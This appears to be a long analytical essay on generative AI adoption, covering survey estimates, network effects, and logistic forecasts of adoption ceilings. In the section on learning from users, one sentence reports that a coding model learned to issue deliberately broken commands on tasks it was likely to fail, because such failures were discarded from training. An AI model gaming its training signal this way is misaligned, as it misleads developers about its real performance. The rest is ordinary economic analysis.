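The survey estimates differ partly because of wording. In February 2026, three surveys asked American workers about AI within a few weeks of one another. The results were 38 percent for chatbots (Pew), 43 percent for generative AI (the economists) and 50 percent for AI of any kind (Gallup). More people said yes when the term was broader. Someone whose scheduling software makes predictions may well count it as AI but wouldn't call it a chatbot.

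Adoption rates also depend on how often people must use AI to be counted. The European Central Bank has published two figures for 2026 from one consumer survey of about 20,000 people in 11 countries. The 44 percent in the table counts weekly use. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) gives 52 percent, most likely because it includes people who use AI less than once a week. By the economists' measure, weekly work use in the United States was 39 percent in May. The European and American figures are not directly comparable, because the European question covers all AI and the American one only generative AI.

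Surveys of firms report different AI adoption rates mainly because most firms are small but most people work for large ones. Allen reports that 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27 percent of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up under 1 percent of the total and employ 56 percent of workers. Suppose 17 percent of the small firms used AI, along with 40 percent of firms with 50 to 249 employees and 80 percent of the large ones. About 19 percent of firms would then use AI, while 56 percent of employees would work for a firm that did.

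That does not close the whole gap, since the executives' figure was 78 percent. The Census Bureau originally asked whether a firm had used AI in producing goods or services, wording meant to capture substantial use. In November 2025 it asked instead about use in any business function, and the share of firms saying yes rose from about 10 to about 18 percent. Among manufacturers it more than doubled. Firms that answered the older question may still count only substantial use. About one respondent in ten doesn't know whether the firm uses AI, and some employees use it without telling anyone. Senior executives may also feel some pressure to say that their company is keeping up.

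Surveys of the whole population disagree just as much. In a poll Ipsos (2026) ran with the research group Epoch AI, half of American adults had used an AI service in the past week. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) puts weekly use of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, at 65 percent in May. The polls were about two months apart, so growth can explain at most a small part of the difference. Comparing levels across different surveys is therefore nearly useless for measuring change, and the best evidence on whether growth is slowing comes from following each survey over time.

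### Is growth slowing?

The number of users is growing more slowly. The economists' figure for use of any kind rose by 10 points in the year to 2025 and by about 6 points the next year. Gallup's share of people who use AI at work a few times a year rose by 8 points over the year to August 2026, but by only 3 points in the last two quarters. In the euro area, the share of workers using AI rose by 15 points to 41 percent in 2025, then by 11 points to 52 percent in 2026. Some slowing is normal once a product has reached more than half of its possible users. Work use in the United States was an exception until May 2026, when it was 10 points higher than a year before. With the August figure, the yearly gain shrinks to 3 points. Whether American work use slowed in 2026 or stopped growing therefore depends on one survey.

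People who use AI are using it more often. In Gallup's surveys, frequent use (a few times a week or more) has risen by 2 to 4 points every quarter since mid-2025. The share of Gallup's AI users who were frequent users rose from 51 percent in August 2025 to 60 percent a year later. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports a much sharper rise in Epoch AI's polling, from 8 percent of adults using AI at least six days a week in March 2026 to 19 percent in August. That poll covers personal as well as work use, which could explain part of the difference from Gallup, where daily use at work rose by only 3 points over roughly the same months.

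For the period before that, the economists' survey found no change in the share of work users who were daily users, which was about 29 percent in November 2024 and the same a year later. The rise in frequency that the polls show may therefore have happened mostly in 2026, or may depend on how each survey defines a frequent user. Comparing the results with later Epoch AI polls won't settle this quickly. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) explains that from October the top answer became "5 or more days", and warns that changes in wording may affect the results.

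Hours spent using generative AI at work grew slightly faster than the number of users. According to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, people spent 4.1 percent of all working hours using generative AI in late 2024 and 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026, a rise of just over half. The number of users grew by just under half over the same period. If users work about as long as everyone else, dividing hours by users implies that the average user spent about 13 percent of their working hours using generative AI in late 2024, 14 percent in May 2026 and 13 percent again in August, or between five and six hours of a 40-hour week each time.

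So the growth in hours came mainly from new users. Average hours per user normally fall as less keen people join, but this average held up, which suggests that existing users were finding more to do with AI. The measure relies on broad ranges, and the top one, more than four hours a day, misses a heavy user going from five hours to eight. It also counts only time spent, so a person who takes ten minutes to hand a long task to an AI system adds ten minutes, however much work the system then does.

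Hours of use could grow a lot without many new users. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did, and which of those they used generative AI for. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations more than 20 percent of workers use it, but the share exceeds 70 percent in only one occupation in six and for no task. People doing nearly identical work differ a great deal in how much they use it. Those who have used AI for longer use it for more tasks, which Bick and colleagues interpret as a sign that learning to use it for one thing makes the next use easier. But people who liked AI from the start would also have used it for longer and for more tasks, so the pattern is weaker evidence of learning than it seems.

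Adoption by firms shows the least sign of slowing. On the Census Bureau's broader question, the share of firms using AI rose nearly 6 points in about nine months, from about 18 percent at the end of 2025 to 19.5 percent in early May 2026 and 23.8 percent in September. The older, narrower question showed a rise of 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, or about 7 points on the new scale if the broader wording raised every figure in proportion. By that rough conversion, firms are adopting AI at least as fast as before. In November 2025 The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported a fall in the same survey, concentrated among the largest businesses. The Census Bureau changed its question that month, so it is impossible to tell whether those firms resumed using AI. Employees surveyed by Gallup also report more adoption by their organizations, up from 38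 percent in late 2025 to 49 percent in August 2026.

Executives expect little more growth in the number of firms using AI. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues first surveyed executives in four countries and had extended the survey to seven by the middle of 2026. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab, firms in most of those countries forecast a decline in their use of generative AI over the next three years, and on balance only 4 percent expect to go from using no AI to using some. American firms' shorter-range plans have been quite accurate. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent planned to be using AI within six months, and about that many were by the end of June. Over 20 percent expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and 19.5 percent were doing so by early May. Three-year forecasts are harder to get right because they depend on tools that firms have not yet seen.

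## Whether generative AI has network effects

A person who asks a chatbot to shorten a contract or correct a formula gets the same answer whether or not anyone else has an account. If that describes most uses, generative AI is a single-user tool like the calculator, and other people's adoption matters only by spreading word of the tool and affecting its price. But AI companies learn from their users, software firms build for popular products, and colleagues pass on what works. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf, may also start to interact with one another. Any of these could create a network effect, although some would only help one brand against its rivals, as Lotus-style menus did among spreadsheets.

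### What one person gets alone

In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) describe a randomized trial that Microsoft ran with 66 large firms. Half of the 7,137 workers received Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, document and meeting programs. Licenses were scarce, so the typical participant had only one close coworker with access. People who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a 31 percent reduction. Their time in meetings did not change, although they used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can reorganize their own inboxes but need their colleagues' agreement to change a meeting. The time saved on email did not depend on the people they corresponded with having Copilot, even though email is itself a networked technology.

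The trial also provides a rough test for a network effect. Among workers with an above-average share of licensed coworkers, access to Copilot saved 1.43 hours a week on email, compared with 1.16 hours for the rest. The difference could easily be due to chance. Even in the first group, an average of only 37 percent of close coworkers had licenses, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. A strong effect would probably have shown up, because a fax machine that reaches 37 percent of its owner's contacts is far more useful than one that reaches almost none.

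Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, find that some American workers use AI in firms that have not adopted it. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) finds that across Europe, how well AI suits the tasks in an occupation strongly predicts who uses it. Both findings fit a tool whose value depends on a person's own work.

The timing of adoption points the same way. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognize AI-written Python code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Among American contributors, the AI-written share rose from nothing in 2020 to about 30 percent at the end of 2024, with jumps after the releases of GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Those releases gave programmers a reason to start if they were waiting for a better tool, but not if they were waiting for enough others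 to join. Publicity could also explain the jumps, since many people learned what AI could do from each launch.

### Learning from users

Users' reactions show an AI company where its model goes wrong, so training on them could improve the product for other users. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how the code editor Cursor does this with Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept or reject.

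Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that writes larger pieces of code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. In a test comparing versions on real users, Composer's edits stayed in people's code 2.28 percent more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

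These gains are small, and they do not measure a network effect because they do not show how much the gain grows with the number of users. Jackson and colleagues report that the training signal is noisy and needs large batches of data, which puts a company with few users at a disadvantage. But a company with ten times as many users as Cursor might still do little better.

More feedback can also teach a model the wrong thing. Composer learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor was discarding those examples instead of counting them as failures. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two public collections of chatbot conversations and found that in one, much of the praise came from users encouraging the model to give harmful answers. Training on the content of complaints improved a model's answers to short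 test questions, but not to longer, more complex ones.

User data mainly benefits the company that collects it, because that company has little reason to share what it learns. The data would raise overall adoption only if the leading product became good enough to attract people who would otherwise not have used generative AI.

### More connected software

An assistant that can read a calendar or place an order is useful for more tasks than one that can only chat. Software firms have the most to gain from connecting their products to the assistants with the most users. The same indirect network effect made popular computers attractive to software writers.

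Whether connecting AI assistants to other software and data helps one brand or AI in general depends on compatibility. In November 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an open standard for these connections, the Model Context Protocol, and OpenAI adopted it the following year. A connection built to a common standard can work with several assistants, so it no longer benefits only one. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025), a legal article, similarly argues that requiring AI services to work together could spread the benefits of network effects to smaller firms and the public. But it relies on an analogy with social media and does not measure network effects in AI.

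The history of other products gives some reason to expect a weak effect. Stremersch and colleagues studied nine markets and found that the supply of software helped predict device sales only for CD players. A chatbot depends less on such complements than most of those devices did, since it is useful without connections to other systems. Many connections, such as one to a company's sales database, also have mostly standalone value, as a spreadsheet's link to the mainframe did. Other users matter mainly because they give somebody a reason to build the connection, and that reason may matter less as AI makes the code easier to write.

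### Prompts and skills within a team

A colleague's tested prompt or saved instructions for a recurring task can spare the next person some trial and error. This is a true network effect, because each new user may contribute something that only other users can apply. The effect is local, since it depends on how many people on the team use AI. Prompts in plain language usually work with rival products, so much of the benefit goes to AI users in general. An assistant set up inside one company's service is harder to move to another.

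There is little evidence that AI becomes more valuable to workers when their coworkers use it too. In the Copilot trial, workers at firms with high overall use were more likely to use Copilot in meetings, and those at firms with low use were more likely to use it for email. Dillon and colleagues suspect that the meeting features are worth more when several people use them. But firms that hold a lot of online meetings may simply have found more use for Copilot. Access to Copilot also cut the time to finish documents with several authors by 54 hours among workers with more licensed coworkers and by 18 hours among the rest. This also suggests a network effect, but the difference could be due to chance.

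AI can benefit a team without creating a network effect. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) quotes a Microsoft developer who used AI to update documentation and build tools for colleagues. Clearer documentation helps even people who never use AI, so it gives them no added reason to start.

AI could also weaken the exchanges through which people share prompts. In an experiment with imagined work situations, *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) found that using AI made people less inclined to ask colleagues for help, although a shared workspace visible to colleagues protected against this. The field experiment *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* points in the other direction. It probably deserves more weight, because people's stated intentions are a poor guide to what they do at work.

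### Agents that deal with other agents

The closest AI equivalent of a fax machine would be an agent that can only deal with other people's agents, for example to agree on a meeting time or negotiate a delivery price. Its first owner would get nothing from it. In April 2025, Google published Agent2Agent, a protocol for exchanges between agents. If agents from different makers follow a common protocol, the network effect will benefit users of AI in general. If agents work only with others of the same brand, companies will buy them in matched sets, as they did with early fax machines.

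Most agents should be easier to launch than the fax machine was, because an agent can email a person or fill in a form on an ordinary website, much as the first mobile phones could call any landline. A company can also put agents at both ends of its own transactions, so it doesn't have to wait for outsiders to adopt them.

It is easy to mistake an assumed network effect among agents for a measured one. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, simulate the economies of China and the United States over 20 years. In the version with network effects, they multiply total output by

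1 + η × (A/N)²

where A is the number of agents, N is the number of workers, and η is the gain when there is one agent per worker. The square reflects Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of its size. Qian and Liu took η from research on LinkedIn, the professional networking site, where estimates ranged from 0.064 to 0.077. They chose 0.07 as their benchmark but used 0.04 in this version.

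People join LinkedIn to reach other people, but two chatbots drafting letters for different employers have no connection with each other. The simulation still treats them as connected. Its starting figure of 44.5 million American agents is just the 28 percent of workers who had used generative AI on the job.

The results follow directly from η. At 0.04, the formula gives the United States an extra 0.31 percent of output at the start and 0.87 percent after 20 years, matching the gains Qian and Liu report. At 0.07, the gains would be 0.55 and 1.5 percent, and at zero there would be none. The simulation therefore estimates what a network effect of a given size would do, but provides no evidence that one exists.

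Even the higher figure would barely change adoption. In the worked example, 70 percent of people buy a single-user tool at a price of 0.3. If other users added up to 7 percent to the tool's value, 71 percent would buy it, by the same formula.

### Colleagues' influence

People are more likely to use AI if their colleagues do, but as with spreadsheets, that influence is not necessarily a network effect. Murphy-Hill and colleagues followed Microsoft engineers for four months from January 2026, when many could first try Copilot CLI, a tool that carries out coding tasks from typed commands. They compared engineers whose coworkers had recently used it with those whose coworkers had not.

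| Coworkers who had recently used the tool | Increase in odds of trying it | Increase in odds of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of those under the same senior manager | 216% | 66% |
| A quarter or more of those who reviewed each other's code | 54% | Similar |
| The engineer's own manager | 82% | 22% |

The comparison accounts for differences between weeks and between large divisions of the company, but Murphy-Hill and colleagues cannot separate influence from the tendency of similar engineers to work together.

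Continued use is a better test for a network effect than first use, because someone who tries a tool out of curiosity may soon drop it. Managers and the wider group have much less influence on continued use, which suggests that they mostly affected whether people tried the tool. Code reviewers' use, however, predicts whether an engineer continues about as well as it predicts whether the engineer tries the tool. Reviewers' work also overlaps most with the engineer's own, so a small network effect is possible. But reviewers and engineers could equally be swapping tips, or working on the kind of code the tool handles well.

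A randomized experiment avoids the problem that colleagues may adopt AI together because they are similar. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) reports that scientists who received AI-generated feedback on their research used language models about 5 percent more over the next year than those who did not. They learned what AI could do from the feedback itself, so no colleague had to use it first.

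Employers also influence AI adoption. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) and found that encouragement, training and in-house chatbots all increased use. In *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (2026), Makridis found in Gallup data that American employees who saw a clear AI strategy at work were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week, though keen users may also be more likely to notice a strategy. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) concludes that peers and supervisors both influence whether people adopt AI. These influences can speed up adoption even if AI doesn't become more useful as more people have it.

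### Keeping up with others

Going without AI can also become a greater disadvantage as more people use it. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. The answers had real consequences because a parent who bid more than a randomly drawn sum received the subscription instead of the money. Parents gave separate answers for cases in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of teenagers in their state used AI. The average offer was more than 60 percent higher when 80 percent of teenagers used AI than when 20 percent did.

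The extra users were strangers who could add nothing to the child's subscription, even though this looks like a network effect. In follow-up experiments, parents did not think AI was any better when more teenagers used it, so they were not treating its popularity as a sign of quality. Among parents who had read that AI might harm reasoning skills, 57 percent preferred a world in which no student used it, compared with 44 percent of other parents. Yet the warning barely changed how much they would pay. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a rat race, in which parents pay to stop their child from falling behind.

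A rat race can produce the same adoption curve as a network effect. Suppose a person who uses AI gets y from it, and a person without it loses yn when a share n of people use it. Using AI is then worth y(1 + n) more than going without, so people buy under the same condition as for the product with added network value. At a price of 0.3, adoption settles at 84 percent in both cases. In the rat race, though, users gain nothing from one another, and the 14 percent of people who would not have bought the single-user tool buy only to avoid the loss. Reluctant people can therefore feel pressure to adopt a single-user tool if they compete with its users, much as suppliers felt pressure to adopt fax.

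Competition can also reduce demand. A polished application letter helps a job seeker less once every applicant has one. Suppose the gain from using AI halves by the time everyone adopts it, and people who go without lose nothing, so that its value is y(1 − 0.5n). At a price of 0.3, only 58 percent would buy it. The first buyers would still get its full value, so adoption would start as early as for any other single-user tool. A negative network effect could thus produce a fast start and a low ceiling, the pattern that, under the ceiling claim, comes from having no network effect at all. But if applicants without AI now look careless, the job seeker has at least as much reason to use it as before. The parents' answers suggest that in education the fear of falling behind matters more than the shrinking gain.

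AI output may also lose value as it becomes common. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) cites a theoretical study by Raghavan, which found that competition among people using generative AI tends to make their work more alike, though stronger competition can counteract this. It also cites experiments and field studies that link AI to less varied writing and peer reviews. In programming, however, Daniotti and colleagues found that developers who used more AI tried more new combinations of software libraries, including some that nobody had used before. Less variety would reduce adoption only if readers or customers noticed and paid less for the work, which these studies do not establish. If different models produce different styles, the loss would fall mainly on users of the most popular brand.

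### Which uses fit the single-user description

| Use of AI | Value to a lone user | What other users add |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, summarizing, coding or answering questions for oneself | High | Tips, and gradual improvement of one brand |
| Meetings, shared documents and a team's saved instructions | Moderate | Possibly more value within the team |
| Agents that deal with people and ordinary websites | High if reliable | Little at first, more as others get agents |
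| Agents that deal only with other agents | Almost none | Nearly all of the value |
| Competing for grades, jobs or readers | High at first | A smaller advantage, or a greater cost of going without |

The first row probably describes what brought in most of today's users, so the single-user description fits generative AI well so far. Competitive uses fit that description less well than they seem to, because the tool works the same for everyone but how much a user gains depends on who else has it. Only agents that need other agents resemble the fax machine, and they could reach people who already have AI for solitary work. If these agents became useful, they could bring a second wave of adoption, as the internet did for the home computer.

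## Forecasting AI adoption from these cases

Generative AI has already taken off, so forecasters now need to estimate where adoption will level off rather than whether it will start as quickly as the calculator did. They usually fit an S-curve to the adoption figures so far and extend it, but curves with many different ceilings fit the same early figures.

### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

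Griliches's logistic formula has three unknowns, which are the ceiling K, the slope b and the midpoint m. Long before the midpoint, the formula is almost the same as

share adopting at time t = (K × e^(−bm)) × e^(bt)

Early data show how fast a product's share is growing, which gives b, and how large the share is. They cannot separate the ceiling, K, from the midpoint, m, because a low ceiling with an early midpoint produces nearly the same early adoption as a high ceiling with a late one. Suppose b is 1 per year for two products. One is heading for 20 percent of the population with its midpoint in year 5, and the other for 100 percent with its midpoint about 19 months later. Both have just under 1 percent in year 2, but in year 10 they have 20 and 97 percent.

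Generative AI is well past that stage, since more than 40 percent of American workers use it for their jobs. The curve should have begun to bend if the ceiling were low, but the bend is still too slight to measure. Take the economists' figures of 40.7 percent for November 2025 and 45.2 percent for May 2026, which FRED had not revised when it updated the series in August. Two figures can fix only two unknowns, so the forecaster has to choose K. The formula then becomes a straight line:

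log of (share / (K − share)) = b × (t − m)

With an adoption ceiling (K) of 60 percent, the left side of the equation rises by 0.370 in six months, from 0.746 in November 2025 to 1.117 in May 2026. Another six months at that pace gives 1.487, or a share of 48.9 percent. With K at 100 percent, the same method gives 49.8 percent. The two forecasts for November 2026 are less than a percentage point apart, but by May 2030 they are 59 and 78 percent.

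| Figures used | Ceiling | August 2026 | November 2026 | May 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 and May 2026 | 60% | 47.2% | 48.9% | 59% |
| November 2025 and May 2026 | 100% | 47.5% | 49.8% | 78% |
| All nine surveys, August 2024 to August 2026 | 60% | 44.1% | 45.4% | 57% |
| All nine surveys, August 2024 to August 2026 | 100% | 44.4% | 46.1% | 70% |
| Actual result | | 40.5% | | |

Both two-figure forecasts missed the August 2026 survey, their first test, by about seven points. That miss is more than 20 times the gap between the forecasts, so it doesn't help in choosing a ceiling. It does show how far one unusual survey can be from any smooth curve. The lower rows of the table show the results of fitting a line to all nine surveys, including the August one. The typical miss is about two points with either ceiling, so the nine surveys together don't settle which ceiling to use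 either.

Three equally spaced figures are enough to calculate a logistic curve's ceiling exactly, which makes the method look more reliable than it is. The November, February and May figures give a ceiling of 48 percent. If the February figure had been 43.0 percent instead of 43.4, the ceiling would have been 70 percent. At 42.9 percent, no logistic curve would fit, because growth would have been speeding up too fast. These differences in the February figure are much smaller than the survey's sampling error of two or three points.

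Gallup's steadier series has the same weakness. The share of employees using AI rose from 46 percent in late 2025 to the 52 percent that Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reported for the second quarter of 2026. Extending that rise gives a forecast for August of 54 percent if adoption levels off at 60 percent, and 55 percent if it levels off at 100 percent. The actual figure was 53 percent, so both forecasts were reasonable, but for May 2030 they are 60 and 88 percent.

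A different kind of curve could explain the drop in August. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, model the use of AI agents as a novelty component that fades plus a useful component that grows:

use at time t = N₀ × e^(−αt) + U × (1 − e^(−βt))

Here N₀ is the initial burst of curiosity, α is the rate at which it fades, U is the long-run level of useful adoption and β is the rate at which people reach it. Unlike a logistic curve, this one can fall, either in a dip before useful adoption takes over or after overshooting its long-run level. Alpay and Alpay show that estimates of α and β become unreliable when the data cover only the start or the end of adoption. A single low survey result is therefore equally consistent with sampling trouble, a temporary dip and a decline after an overshoot.

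A forecaster would need at least another year of survey data to tell a ceiling of 60 percent from one of 100 percent, and longer if the surveys stay as erratic as they were in 2026. The two-figure curves for those ceilings are 2.5 points apart in May 2027, which is still within sampling error, and almost 5 points apart that November.

### What history could add

Home computers were once in a similar position. Suppose a forecaster in 1989 had fitted curves to the two available census figures, 8.2 percent of households in 1984 and 15 percent in 1989. A curve with a ceiling of 40 percent gives 21.6 percent for 1993, and one with a ceiling of 100 percent gives 23.3. The actual figure was 22.8, too close to both forecasts to show which ceiling was better. For 2003 the same curves give 35 and 54 percent, but the actual figure was 62. Even the 100 percent ceiling gave too low a forecast because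 the product changed in the meantime.

Single-user tools have levelled off at different shares of homes, so their history doesn't help forecasters choose between a ceiling of 60 percent and one of 100 percent for AI adoption. In 2001, about half of American homes had a dishwasher, and nearly all had a refrigerator.

Knowing that generative AI is mostly a single-user tool does not narrow the range of forecasts much, but it does suggest which facts to look for. A chatbot has few of the cost and installation obstacles that kept dishwashers out of many homes. The remaining limit is the one that applied to spreadsheets, which is whether a person's work gives them a reason to use the tool.

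### A ceiling built up from jobs

A forecaster can estimate that limit one occupation at a time:

ceiling = sum over occupations of (share of all workers × share of them who would eventually use the tool)

The adoption ceiling for spreadsheets would include most accountants but few machine operators. Suppose that 40 percent of workers have jobs in which generative AI helps with most tasks, and nine in ten of them will use it. Another 35 percent have jobs in which it helps with some tasks, and half of them will use it. The remaining 25 percent have little use for it, but one in five will use it anyway. The ceiling is then 58.5 percent, close to the lower ceiling in the table. These shares are invented, and the hard part of estimating the ceiling is replacing them with evidence.

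Researchers have rated how much AI could help with each task in an occupation. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), Baily, Byrne and colleagues take these exposure scores as a sign that AI could spread widely, but they also cite a warning that the scores are very sensitive to their assumptions. Bick and colleagues compared these scores with what workers reported and found that the scores explain only part of the variation in AI use between occupations and tasks. They report in a summary of the study that only 40 percent of occupations and fewer than 3 percent of tasks have at least half of workers using AI.

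The ceiling on AI adoption depends on why those shares are low. If an accountant avoids AI because it makes too many mistakes in their work, the ceiling may be close to current use. If the accountant has not learned how to use it, a colleague's example could be enough to get them started, and the ceiling is much higher. Use varies widely among people doing almost the same job, which is a reason to take the second possibility seriously, although some of them may never want to use AI.

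A job-based ceiling on adoption can easily be too low. According to FRED, 49.6 percent of managers used generative AI for work in the second quarter of 2025, and 71.9 percent did a year later. A forecaster who used the earlier figure to set a ceiling of 70 percent for managers would have been wrong within 12 months. In construction, 43.5 percent of workers used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, close to the national average, although the industry might seem to have little use for a text generator. It employs estimators and office staff as well as bricklayers. The construction figure had been 51.4 percent one quarter earlier. The fall probably reflects the small number of construction workers in the survey, so a ceiling for a single industry is even harder to estimate than a national one.

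### Why the ceiling moves

Alpay and Alpay define the ceiling as the share of tasks, weighted by how much work they involve, in which AI leaves the user better off in the long run. The gain depends on how often AI succeeds, how much a success is worth, how much harm a failure does, and the time and trouble of using it. For example, suppose a correct answer saves $10 of work, a wrong one costs $30 to repair, and checking costs $3 either way. If AI is right 80 percent of the time, the user loses an average of $1 per task. At 90 percent, the user gains $3, so a modest improvement in reliability makes the task count toward the ceiling.

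The spreadsheet's ceiling also moved, but a 1997 spreadsheet still did calculations. New versions of AI can take on different kinds of work, such as carrying out a long series of steps without supervision. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives even odds that by 2030 an AI model will succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person at least eight hours. By late 2026, agents were already finishing many software tasks of about that length, though perhaps not as reliably. A job-based ceiling from 2024, when most people used AI to draft and summarize text, would have left out most such work.

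Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, models firms as moving toward a ceiling on AI deployment that rises as AI improves. Each industry's ceiling depends on its tasks, data and regulations, and the one for investment banking is more than twice as high as the one for construction. A firm moves toward its ceiling in three successive S-curves instead of one. Barr makes the third curve 30 percent less steep than the second because AI agents in real use still work with limited autonomy.

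The structure of Barr's model is more useful than its numbers. Barr chose many of the values by judgment, applied the model to 14 companies, and calls the result illustrative. The check against later profit margins covers only ten firms. The model also measures how deeply a firm uses AI, so its ceilings don't translate into shares of workers.

Successive curves are even harder to identify from early data than a single one. Suppose one wave of work use levels off at 50 percent, and a second wave adds 30 points, reaching its midpoint in May 2029 with a slope of 1.5 a year. The total almost matches the survey figures for November 2025 and May 2026. It is 48 percent in November 2026, close to the single-curve forecasts, and about 75 percent in May 2030. A forecaster looking at the first wave alone in 2027 would see growth flattening near 50 percent and might reasonably conclude that adoption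 was almost complete. The home computer's history suggests that forecasters could realistically make this mistake.

Baily and colleagues give an economic reason to expect later waves of adoption. An ordinary innovation stops adding to growth once its market is saturated. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving and prompts other inventions, which restarts the adoption cycle. They find suggestive evidence that generative AI is a general-purpose technology. Their argument concerns productivity, but it implies that an adoption ceiling fitted to any one version of AI will probably be too low.

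### Published forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and government. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) reports that the median expert expects AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, gives the panel's forecasts for earlier years as 4 percent in 2025 and 8 percent in 2027. The experts were forecasting future results of the economists' own survey, or of a similar study, so the forecasts and the survey results can be compared directly.

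The share was 6.3 percent in the May 2026 survey and 5.3 percent in August. To reach 18 percent by mid-2030, it would have to grow about 30 percent a year from the May figure or 36 percent a year from the August one. It grew 33 percent a year between late 2024 and May 2026, so the panel in effect expects that pace to continue for four more years. Measured through August, the growth rate was only 16 percent a year, which would bring the share to 9 or 10 percent in 2030.

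The forecast depends more on intensity of use than on the number of users, because

share of working hours = share of workers who use AI × share of their hours spent using it

Users spent about 13 percent of their working hours with AI in August. If that share stayed the same, adoption ceilings of 60 and 100 percent would put AI use at about 8 and 10 percent of all working hours by May 2030. Even if every worker used AI, the total would be only 13 percent. For the panel to be right, the average user would have to spend 23 to 30 percent of the working week with AI, or roughly 9 to 12 hours.

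The historical cases make the panel's forecast look hard to reach. Even with home computers, which people used more as the software improved, the share of adult owners who used theirs rose only from 53 to 71 percent in 13 years. AI's abilities have changed faster than those of any earlier product in the comparison, so the panel could still be right. The Manifold traders were very unsure. Their median was between 20 and 25 percent, and they saw a one-in-five chance that the share would exceed 50 percent, although few people had traded on the question.

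Executives expect much less change in the number of adopters. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 69 percent used AI and 75 percent expected to use it within three years. A gain of six points in three years suggests that adoption is close to its ceiling.

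About nine in ten of the same executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Yet for the next three years, the executives forecast that it would raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and cut employment by 0.7 percent. American employees who answered the same questions expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. Most of the gain the executives expect would have to come from firms that already use AI.

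The earlier cases make that combination plausible. Many firms had a few computers long before most of their staff used one, and the share of workers with a computer kept rising for years. But there is also reason to doubt the six points. Fax consultants underestimated sales in 1988 because they extrapolated from a market that was about to change, and the executives may be doing the same.

In *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits*, the market-research firm EMARKETER forecasts that more than half of American internet users will use generative AI by 2027 and almost 60 percent by 2030. Growth of about three points a year would suggest a ceiling not far above 60 percent. But a Harvard University survey already put use at 60.8 percent among Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2026. The survey covers a different population because it leaves out older people, who were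 also slow to go online. Even so, EMARKETER's figure for 2030 may be too low or may count use more strictly, and nobody could score the forecast without first settling the definition. A forecast of internet adoption based on the households that were uninterested in 2003 would soon have been too low as well.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI will transform society only as fast as people and organizations change, which will be more slowly than AI's abilities improve. They give no percentage. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which were transformative but not beyond human control.

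The historical cases suggest that the need for organizational change is a good reason to expect hours and output to lag behind the number of users, but a weak reason to expect that number to grow slowly. One person can start using a chatbot or a spreadsheet without asking anyone, so the number of users can grow quickly even if the organization changes nothing else. The slow changes were those that needed agreement, such as how schools used calculators in lessons or how long meetings lasted in Microsoft's Copilot trial.

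People who expect faster change reply that sufficiently capable AI could remove the obstacles, for example by redesigning a firm's procedures or by running a new firm that has no old procedures. Kapoor and colleagues call this view technological determinism. Past cases are little help here because no calculator or fax machine could reorganize an office. The disagreement is about whether the obstacles are mostly work that AI could do, such as rewriting software, or mostly decisions that people want to keep, such as who is liable for a mistake.

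| Forecast | Quantity | Latest figure | Expected later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, November 2025 | Share of US working hours assisted by generative AI | 5.3% (August 2026) | 18% in 2030 |
| Executives, November 2025 to January 2026 | Share of firms using AI, four countries | 69% | 75% within three years |
| EMARKETER, 2026 | Share of US internet users who use generative AI | No matching figure | Almost 60% in 2030 |
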